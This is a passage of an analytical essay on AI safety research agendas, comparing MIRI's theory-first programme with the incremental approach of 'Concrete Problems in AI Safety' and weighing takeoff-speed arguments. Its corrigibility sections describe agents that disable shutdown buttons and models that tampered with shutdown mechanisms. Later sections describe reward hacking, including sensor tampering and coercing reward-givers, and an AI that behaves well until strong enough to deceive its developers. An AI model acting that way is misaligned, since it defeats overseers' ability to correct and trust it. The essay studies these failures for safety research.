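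A fast takeoff makes it more necessary to develop safety theory in advance, but no easier, and the theory might not apply to the machines that are eventually built. Thorstad notes that safety methods for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely useless for deep learning. He makes the point about distant threats, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants the theory finished before the machine exists.

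### Thorstad's critique and the replies

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks its defenders should provide correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. He cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, whereas the projections he uses level off at about 11 billion around 2100. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold.

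He also expects bottlenecks. If a computation has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole runs only ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. These points count heavily against an explosion that depends on new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better software could drive one on a fixed stock of chips. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown. Scarce computing power for experiments and months-long training runs would still slow the process, though it finds plausible ways around both. Even if bottlenecks limited the speedup to tenfold, five years of research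 would take only six months.

The objection that people quote most is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad's best example is the semiconductor industry, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so that each doubling of chip capacity took about eighteen times the effort. Surely AI research will go the same way? It may, and growth could still accelerate. Ord shows how, with a standard model from growth economics:

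$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With a fixed human workforce, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, labour is computing power times A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β, even though each doubling is harder than the last.

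The semiconductor figures suggest that this condition is plausible. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold. If the researchers had been software running on these chips, and their output had grown in proportion to the chips' power, research output would have grown far more than the effort each doubling required.

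The same figures bear on Thorstad's charge that Bostrom misread history. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, though Bostrom assumed it was. He then infers that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, but the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling, while Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as much capacity as a doubling in 1971, so recalcitrance per unit fell steeply, roughly as $I^{-0.8}$ where Bostrom had $I^{-1}$. With that correction, Bostrom's model still predicts an explosion if capacity on a chip is the same thing as intelligence.

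Thorstad's strongest objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. Transistor counts have risen about 33-million-fold since 1972, but few people would say that computers are 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil-reservoir modelling. If the useful research an AI can do grows only with the logarithm of its computing power, the semiconductor figures imply growth that eventually falls below exponential.

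Some of that linearity comes from the choice of scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that Elo, the usual rating for chess and Go, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't show that research ability grows exponentially. To show that, one would need to establish which scale matters for designing better AI.

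Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson wrote a reply to Thorstad and other critics that assumes twice the computing power gives twice as many researchers. In the discussion under its announcement, *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a sceptic objected that five copies of ChatGPT don't produce ideas that are five times as good. The response was that the copies would work on different tasks. It imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory, instead of hiring more people, who would on average be worse than she is. The sceptic accepted this for a few Avas but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots. Both seem right over some range. The growth argument depends on how many copies it takes before the returns drop, which a thought experiment can't settle.

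Whether growth is sustained matters less for safety than Thorstad's critique suggests. A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum digest of his paper, asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Someone, apparently Thorstad himself, replied that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That is a reasonable standard for a singularity, but attempts to correct an AI system can fail long before growth meets it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI in ways that matter for safety.

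*From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and notes that friction typically bends such curves into an S-shape. But even if the a = 1.5 curve flattened completely at 100, the last tenfold gain, from 10 to 100, would still have taken only 4.3 months.

Ord's own doubts about singularities don't remove this problem. He shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes a fixed time, AI's ability can't become infinite by any finite date, however large the improvements. Suppose each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus its square. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, 42 and then 1,806. If each generation takes six months, there is no singularity, and people have half a year to examine each system before the next one arrives. But when they switch on the system at 1,806, the strongest one they have studied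 is at 42.

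## How the abrupt premise shaped MIRI's choice of problems

Someone who expects AI to become vastly more capable in a single generation has good reason to work on problems that can be studied before such a system exists. All six topics in the MIRI agenda are of this kind. But Soares and Fallenstein chose them by looking for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to delegate to machines, rather than by asking what a fast takeoff would require.

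### Four filters

Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if it was concrete enough for someone to make progress on it immediately. They thought most of the work of aligning a real smarter-than-human system could not begin until somebody had a working design, so they looked for work that could begin earlier. That reasoning holds at any speed of takeoff, but waiting is riskier when takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasted twenty years, people could do much of the work during it with the machines then available, and tractability in 2014 would be a weaker reason to pick a problem.

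Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial, but the agenda leaves it out because many people already worked on it. They also avoided problems that ordinary AI research would probably solve. Predicting which problems those are is mostly a guess about other researchers' interests, though ordinary research will solve more if it has more time before dangerous systems arrive.

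MIRI selected focused problems, meaning those whose solutions would help people design aligned systems rather than intelligent systems in general. This choice reflects MIRI's worry that powerful AI might arrive before the tools to use it safely, which could happen without a fast takeoff.

The choice of which work to delegate to machines depends most on the pace of progress. Soares and Fallenstein thought people could safely leave computer vision to a capable automated engineer, but not corrigibility or any task that people did not yet understand. A machine could look for faster approximations to Bayesian inference, since people already understand what Bayesian inference is. It would be much riskier to ask it for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" if nobody had yet invented probability theory.

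If takeoff lasted a few hours, people would have no chance to delegate any problems. They would have to solve all of them in advance, including those the agenda leaves out because they could be delegated. In this respect, the agenda assumes a slower takeoff than its reputation suggests.

### Trusting a smarter successor

Vingean reflection is the topic most closely tied to self-improvement. It is named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter-than-human agent will do. An AI that designs a smarter successor has the same difficulty. If it could work out every action the successor would take, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor, without knowing each action it will take. Soares and Fallenstein thought existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys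 its rules of engagement, but not that an AI acting as a general will run a whole war well.

MIRI explicitly cited the intelligence explosion as a motive here. In *New report* (2015), which announced the supporting paper on this topic, MIRI said it was vital that the result of such an explosion be aligned with human interests, and presented reliable reasoning about future versions as part of that task.

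MIRI's researchers mostly studied agents that rely on formal proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a post introducing his paper with Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky (2013) explained why testing would not be enough. If an AI runs an independent 1% risk of catastrophe each time it rewrites itself, the chance of avoiding one is 37% after 100 rewrites and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A proof carries no such risk at each step. If its axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, however many rewrites there are. The calculation does not depend on how fast the rewrites happen, but it applies only if nobody can reverse a bad one. If people examined each version and could restore the previous one, most of these failures would be ordinary bugs.

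*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this type. The agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests an alternative, with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

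Now let the suggestion be "replace yourself with a smarter agent built the same way". By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that the successor will only ever take its fallback action or an action it has proved to be at least as good. To approve the replacement, the agent needs one more step, from "the successor has proved it" to "it is true". This looks harmless, especially if both use the same formal system, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks it. For any consistent formal system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

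$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\text{"}T \text{ proves } X\text{"} \rightarrow X), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } X$$

If a formal system T can prove that any proof it has of a statement would be correct, then T can already prove the statement itself. For example, if T could prove that any proof it has of "0 = 1" would be correct, it could also prove "0 = 1" and would be inconsistent.

The agent doesn't know which action its successor will choose, so it has to prove that the successor's proofs about every possible action would be correct. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if it can already prove that every possible action, including destroying the world, is at least as good as the fallback of doing nothing. A sound agent can't prove that, so it can't approve the successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

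An obvious remedy, giving the agent an extra axiom that says it may trust its own formal system, can make an agent put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares showed this with an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some point. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Because it reasons the same way at every step, it never presses the button.

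One partial solution is for the agent to start with a strong formal system and give each successor a weaker one, which the stronger system can prove sound. But an agent that starts with seven weaker systems below its own can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein had also found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove the next sound for a limited class of statements, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". This permits any number of rewrites, though Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

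Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that real AI systems don't choose their actions by formal proof. But they expected similar difficulties in other frameworks, and pointed to a probabilistic system by Christiano and others that put off pressing the button in almost the same way. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport took up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketched proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would not prefer to modify themselves, but only under strong assumptions, and wrote that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as a limit on self-improving AI, and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

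In the comments under his post, Yudkowsky argued that even a wrong formal model lets people state exactly what it fails to do. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which had helped him say precisely what he disliked about it. That is a reasonable defence of starting somewhere. A commenter later objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of advanced AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant, and researchers could wait until it was clearer what the real thing would look like. But waiting is a good plan only if there is enough time between when the design becomes clear and when it becomes dangerous, so the commenter's alternative needs a slow takeoff.

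Vingean reflection is probably in the agenda because MIRI pictured a seed AI rewriting itself with nobody else checking. In a slow takeoff, people would also judge the AI's successor, so the AI's own judgment would be less decisive. Those people would then have to trust something they couldn't predict, and Demski and colleagues list this among the uses of their theorems. The general problem of trust therefore remains in a slow takeoff, though it is harder to justify demanding a proof that holds through a thousand unsupervised rewrites.

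### The shutdown button

Corrigibility fits the abrupt premise less well. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is about making AI systems accept correction, which agents have reason to resist by default. It studies a small version of the problem, in which programmers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, and that tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. The agent should also build the same behaviour into any new agents it creates.

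Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility from finishing its task and 1 unit from shutting down. It gains 9 units by disabling the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 20, it gains 10 by tricking someone into pressing the button. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction θ that makes the two outcomes exactly equal:

$$\theta = E[U_{\text{task}} \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_{\text{shutdown}} \mid \text{press}]$$

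Here the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, and the agent no longer cares whether anyone presses the button.

An agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown button is pressed has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a frayed wire would lower its utility by 0.1, the agent will leave the wire alone. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore requires the agent to want to preserve the button as well as to be neutral about its use. When MIRI announced the corrigibility paper in October 2014, it described the problem as "wide-open", since no proposal met all the conditions.

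Soares and Fallenstein also rejected two simpler approaches. An agent that is uncertain about morality and learns values from people would still resist changes to its learning framework, even if that framework was flawed. An agent that is penalized for deception would look for conduct that deceives people without meeting the technical definition, so they wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive.

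None of this depends on how fast AI improves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the original criteria across a broad class of environments with an off switch and a way for the agent to tamper with its reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes the criteria themselves. It drops the rule against the agent causing a shutdown request, because people might want an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

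By including corrigibility in its agenda, MIRI left room for some iteration during development, though not necessarily much. A shutdown button helps only if someone can press it before the catastrophe is over, and an hour might be enough time for that but not for working out what went wrong. Someone certain that takeoff would last only minutes would have little use for corrigibility research, except perhaps to keep an early system from resisting shutdown before takeoff began.

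Researchers can now also study corrigibility in existing AI systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to a shutdown request partway through recorded tasks, including software-engineering benchmarks. It cites experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. No system in 2014 could have supplied such data.

### If the challenge were far simpler

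In his July 2015 post for MIRI, Soares gave another justification for the research, one that does not depend on how fast AI progresses. He proposed looking for problems that people could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler than it is. In his example, you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories and laboratories, and you must write a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take apart anything to get the carbon.

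Nobody knew, and more computing power would not have helped. Soares contrasted this with computer vision. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program could treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that don't fit what it has seen, and give the answers that the rest predict will score well. It never needs to look inside a hypothesis, because the score comes out as a number. (The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best strategy is to break it open and change the score.)

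A diamond-maker has no such score. It needs a model of the world, a prediction of what each plan would do, and a way to find the carbon atoms in each prediction and count the diamond. An arbitrary program that predicts the right observations has no part labelled "carbon atom". Even if the programmers found the atoms, the machine might later replace its model with one made of protons and electrons, and then one made of quantum fields, and would have to recognise diamond in each. Soares took this as a sign that a concept was missing. He drew a comparison with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the one before, and said that someone who still believed this was not ready to write a chess program.

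Decision theory and logical uncertainty pass the same test, because a faster computer would not fix the standard theory in either area. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program playing against an exact copy of itself does better by cooperating, because the copy will make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and so recommends defection. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. You might have the full plans of a complicated machine and still not know which chute a ball will come out of, but standard probability theory assumes that you would.

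Soares and Fallenstein thought causal reasoning might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system, which could then act badly in ways its designers had not foreseen. They wanted methods known to make good decisions even "beyond the oversight and control of humans". The need for such methods is much clearer once people can no longer step in.

Soares's argument depends on pace in a similar way. He granted that researchers could probably have taken neural networks a long way with half-formed substitutes for probability theory, but he claimed they would have had more trouble making the networks highly reliable. An engineer can improve a swaying bridge without a finished theory of bridges, provided the bridge can be closed to traffic. Whether half-formed substitutes are good enough for AI depends on how many failures people can survive and learn from. Without a forecast of pace, then,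 the argument can show where theory is missing, but not that people must supply it before they build the machine.

### The same standard for learning systems

Taylor and colleagues brought much of this into machine learning in 2016. Their example of a system meant to put a sandwich in a room is an everyday version of the diamond problem. Programmers can train the system using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food appears. A system that props up a photograph of a sandwich, puts a rock on the scale and fools the person will get the same reward as one that delivers a sandwich. The programmers could add more sensors, but Taylor and colleagues doubted that this would work against a very capable system. They wanted a system that would rate fooling all the sensors as a failure, even if it knew how to do it.

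In general, Taylor and colleagues judged a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of a strategy. Many AI systems of 2016 did not pursue their goals to extremes because they couldn't, and Taylor and colleagues expected this protection to disappear as systems improved. They gave the example of a program that learns a video game from its score. A weak learner plays the game properly, but a stronger one may instead find a glitch that gives it a huge score. Tests on the weak learner would not have revealed this fault.

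They also wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes". An old story about a neural network shows how they hoped to get them. In the story, the network had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones and did very well. Researchers then noticed that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to detect brightness.

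"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning would have caught this. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and answers only when they all agree. If it were shown an American tank in bright sunshine, the hypotheses "Soviet tanks look like this" and "Soviet pictures are bright" would give different answers, so it would ask a person. Under certain conditions, it asks only a limited number of times and makes no critical errors. By contrast, a method that is right 95% of the time makes 50,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and Taylor and colleagues considered even one potentially unacceptable. But efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee required one of the hypotheses to be correct, so they were far from applicable to modern neural networks.

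This standard assumes that a single mistake after the "certain period" could be catastrophic. It doesn't assume a takeoff too fast for people to take part, because the period leaves room for learning under human supervision. The standard is strict because the stakes are high, and meeting it wouldn't be worth the effort for a company whose worst error would lose it a few customers.

### Whether the case needs a fast takeoff

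In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four arguments for the most theoretical part of MIRI's programme, which includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection but not corrigibility. The most modest is that the research helps with some topics relevant to safety. A stronger one is that people are too confused about agency to align advanced AI, and that becoming less confused is essential. The two most ambitious are that the research could produce a theory precise enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up, or one precise enough to predict how an arbitrary agent will behave.

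In Rice and Manheim's logical summary, the programme is promising if AI safety matters, if safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and if at least one of the stronger arguments is right. Takeoff speed is not one of these premises, but the second can depend on an unstated assumption about it. Safety research on machine learning is much more likely to succeed if researchers can try it on a long series of gradually stronger systems. Someone who expects no such series will be more likely to dismiss that research, and will therefore find the case for theory stronger.

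In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, summarized the case for MIRI's theory roughly as follows: people will be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough, small design mistakes could then be catastrophic, and designers who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes. He agreed with a good deal of this. But he thought that if a lack of theory did leave people exposed to unknown problems, some of those problems would probably cause failures in earlier systems, and attentive researchers could then go back to the theory. He was fairly sure, though, that certain failures would not appear early, particularly those of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to.

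Dewey had other doubts unrelated to pace. Rice and Manheim report that he noted AIXI and similar formal ideals had not seemed applicable to real AI systems, and that he thought new ones might require too many resources to use. He considered it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He gave a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, which he still thought was enough to justify some funding.

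Soares replied that catastrophe was not the most likely result of a serious flaw. He expected a safety-conscious team either to fail to build general AI, or to see clearly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it "in any reasonable amount of time". In the second case, unlike one where an AI goes wrong overnight, the team has noticed the failure and kept the system under control, but it lacks a theory that might take decades to develop. A slow takeoff would help such a team only if it could wait that long and its rivals waited too.

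## The case for learning from systems as they improve

People could expect to learn from successive AI systems and still think alignment was hard. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it so hard that nobody would manage it by theory alone. He argued this on 27 October 2013 at a meeting with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, also took part. Both helped write *Concrete Problems* less than three years later.

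MIRI published a 62-page transcript of the meeting in January 2014, with a short summary of the disagreements. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the quotations from it may not be the speakers' exact words.

### A laboratory where you can poke the AI

According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky said that everyone seemed to be picturing a moment when someone gives an AI its goals, presses "go" and has to live with the result. He doubted that this moment would come, and if it did, he expected it to follow "a lot of opportunities to do testing and discovery" that were impossible in 2013. He accepted that people would have to solve philosophical problems about what an AI should value, but he wanted to solve them in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI", with more advanced AI as a tool. He put the chance of success without that tool at "basically zero" and allowed that the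 problem might remain almost impossible even with it.

Yudkowsky answered the point about pace in his part of the summary, which he wrote after the meeting. He said there that development "may be faster and harder-to-control than we would like", and that by the time the tools were much better, people might no longer have the time or ability to make progress. He also doubted that anyone could build AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe. In the meeting, he mostly attacked the plan for being vague. Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky wanted a concrete proposal for how human supervisors would correct an AI's values. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he would then point out "how it will kill you instead".

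Yudkowsky also said he would be more optimistic if progress toward superintelligence produced a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last, that people "could plot on neat charts." So he largely agreed with Karnofsky that gradual progress would give people a better chance, but he didn't expect it because he thought a self-improving AI would take off suddenly.

Even a long record of good behaviour would not have reassured Yudkowsky, though. He accepted that a thousand trials can predict the next one if they all come from the same distribution, like draws from a barrel. But an AI that becomes superintelligent leaves that distribution. Suppose programmers run an AI 10,000 times and find that it makes people happy, when its real goal is to make them smile. As long as it can get smiles only by making people happy, every test goes well. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers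 everything in smiling faces, whether or not anyone is happy.

Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI implausible. Amodei said it would need a detailed model of what makes people happy in order to get smiles, so its goal seemed strangely crude by comparison. Steinhardt pointed out that the world changes all the time, and that a system unable to cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI does understand happiness but has a different goal. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, so "reality bites back" and the system can correct itself, but a wrong goal causes no prediction errors that would lead the AI to change it.

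Yudkowsky seems right about goals, but Steinhardt's point has a stronger version. If an AI becomes a thousand times more capable in a single step, its developers have never seen how well their methods work after such a change. If it gets there in ten doublings, they find out ten times whether a method that worked on one system also works on the next. They learn how far to trust their extrapolations, as well as whether each system is safe. This is probably the best argument for the incremental premise, but it fails if an important ability, such as the ability to fool the developers, appears all at once between one doubling and the next. In Yudkowsky's example, the doublings help only if the AI starts faking a few smiles while people can still stop it.

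Developers might avoid the problem if they could see an AI's goals by looking inside it. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected developers to have many of an advanced AI's components well before the whole system, and to be able to test them as much as they liked.

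### MIRI's readers make the same objection

When the MIRI agenda came out, one reader commented online that safety and capability would have to develop together, so an agenda that didn't involve building capable systems might need revision. In this reader's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another commenter pointed out that engineers of bridges and aircraft knew the basic physics but still had to experiment because of complications in materials and airflow. There was also a complaint that MIRI's priorities made sense only if takeoff would be fast.

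Soares agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be immensely valuable, but nobody had one, and he thought it unwise to put off safety research until somebody did. He also doubted that the AI of the time was close enough to general intelligence for experiments on it to be relevant later.

In 2015 a reader asked why people couldn't test safety on a hundred childlike AIs and keep the safest designs as the population grew larger and more intelligent. Soares endorsed another commenter's answer, that this would require safety guarantees that stay strong when a system gets more resources. Such guarantees are reasonable to want, but engineers don't need them when progress is gradual. If people can examine every generation, they can use a method that might fail, as long as it fails slowly enough for them to notice.

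### How the premise picked the five problems

*Concrete Problems* departs from Soares on his doubt about relevance. Its co-author Steinhardt had published his own view in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He defined AI as technology that does tasks with little or no human guidance. "Advanced" AI would do more complex and general tasks than were possible at the time, and "highly capable" AI would outperform humans in all or nearly all domains. These definitions put superhuman AI at the far end of a scale that already included existing software. The essay moves from ordinary engineering to extraordinary engineering, and then to near-term research with long-term goals. *Concrete Problems* credits it as one of its inspirations.

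Amodei explained the premise two months after the paper came out, in an interview published for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, and he accepted that people might eventually face the extreme scenarios they described. He called his difference with them "more tactical" and said it concerned "the empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that the system has one part of it but not another, and tries again. He thought Bostrom's scenarios would result if the same problems occurred in a system more powerful than humans.

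This argument requires the problems to keep roughly the same form as systems become stronger. It is compatible with fast progress, and in the same interview Amodei said that AI was advancing very quickly.

To suit this feedback loop, a problem has to be visible in existing systems, at least in a small way, and open to experiment. It also has to get worse as AI improves, or there is little reason to start early. Olah described all five as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". According to Jeff Kaufman's notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei later held that safety work should also be valuable as ordinary machine-learning research, even to someone who doesn't care about long-term safety. He thought this test would keep the work grounded.

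| Problem | What people had already seen by 2016 | First experiment the paper proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Very little | Move a block through a course of vases |
| Reward hacking | Game-playing agents that won by exploiting glitches | Give an agent a way to distort its own perceptions |
| Scalable oversight | Human judgment too expensive to use on every decision | Learn a simple control task with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts |
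| Safe exploration | Robot helicopters that needed a built-in rule to climb when too near the ground | Build simulated worlds with varied traps that a clever agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Speech recognisers that were confident in wrong transcripts of noisy speech | Train a speech system that knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

Side effects fit these criteria least well, since the vase is a thought experiment. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had barely studied the problem, and suggested this might be because the environments of the time were simple. Their case for studying side effects relied more on a forecast that the problem would grow than on evidence that it already existed.

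### Side effects, step by step

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to spare a vase in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage, such as walls and electrical sockets. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. They expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them.

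The simplest version penalises the distance between the current state of the world, $s_t$, and its initial state, $s_0$:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

The number λ determines how heavily change counts. Say the delivery is worth 10 points and the detour round the vase costs 1 point in lost time. With no penalty, the robot scores 10 by knocking the vase over and 9 by going round, so it knocks it over. If a broken vase adds a penalty of 5, those scores become 5 and 9, and the robot goes round. (Moving the box is also a change, but it costs the same on either route.)

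Then someone comes in to move a chair, which would add a penalty of 3 points. The robot loses only 1 point if it stops them, so it ends up 2 points better off. The penalty is the same whoever causes the change, so, as Amodei and colleagues noted, an agent with this penalty would resist every source of change, including natural processes and people's actions.

A better version compares the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing:

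$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_t^{\text{null}})$$

Here $s_t^{\text{null}}$ is the state at the same moment under a passive policy, in which the robot stands still. The vase is still safe, because it would have survived under that policy. The chair would have moved anyway, so the robot loses nothing by allowing this. If the robot blocks the person, it now loses 1 point for the effort and another 3 for making the state differ from $s_t^{\text{null}}$.

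This baseline has its own flaws. Doing nothing can be destructive, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting instead from a policy that people already know to be safe, even if it is inefficient, and improving on it, but this works only where somebody has such a policy. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world and measures distance. A spinning fan counts as constant if the designer records only that it is on, but as continually changing if the designer records the position of each blade.

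Another flaw in the formula is that it penalises the robot for catching the vase when it is about to fall by itself, because the world then differs from the baseline. Amodei and colleagues recognised the general difficulty that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, and that there's no need to avoid one that everybody likes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising influence, so that a robot would not even carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about its future surroundings. It doesn't track harm very well. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent either presses it or doesn't. If someone writes down ten of the agent's yes-or-no choices, that can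 count as ten bits, though only a page in a notebook has changed. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Another proposal was to learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

In the experiment with the block and the vases, nobody tells the agent to avoid the vases. The goal stays the same, but the obstacle course changes at random in every attempt, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a safe route. The researchers test whether an agent with a general penalty learns to leave the vases alone. They also need to score how well the agent moves the block, because an agent that never moves breaks nothing.

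This experiment shows the appeal of the incremental approach. The spinning fan and the dropped box are faults in a formula, and researchers can find them in a simulation using only some computer time. But success would show only that a penalty learned with one arrangement of vases still works with another, and Amodei and colleagues said that even a good penalty would not replace extensive testing.

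### Reward hacking and scalable oversight

Reward hacking was the best documented of the problems in 2016, and researchers have since found it in frontier models. Amodei and colleagues argued that cases of it had common causes and shouldn't each be treated as one designer's mistake. One cause is that a measure can stop tracking the goal once a system optimises the measure. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it does more work, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Another cause is that the reward always comes from something physical, such as a sensor or a person, which the agent might be able to tamper with. If a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to "coerce or harm" them.

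The proposed experiment builds on the delusion box, which lets an agent distort what it perceives so that it seems to be doing well. Amodei and colleagues wanted worlds where this could happen naturally, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for the agent to alter the light around it. They aimed to find learning methods that keep an agent working on the real task even when distorting its perceptions is easier.

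Scalable oversight deals with goals that are sound but take too long to check often. The office robot's real goal might be how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No one can do that for every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check. It might find that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed verdict quite well, and later that looking for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well. It also has to learn when these signs stop being reliable. If it hides a mess under the rug, the user looks pleased, but the room would score badly in a detailed inspection.

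In the experiment with a reward in only 10% of attempts, the simplest approach is to discard the other 90%, which makes learning slow. A good method would use those attempts to learn almost as fast as if every attempt had a reward. For Atari games, Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the agent read its score from the screen, then adding a way for it to change the displayed score without changing the real one. The same game can then test both oversight and reward hacking.

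### What the list shared with MIRI's, and what it lacked

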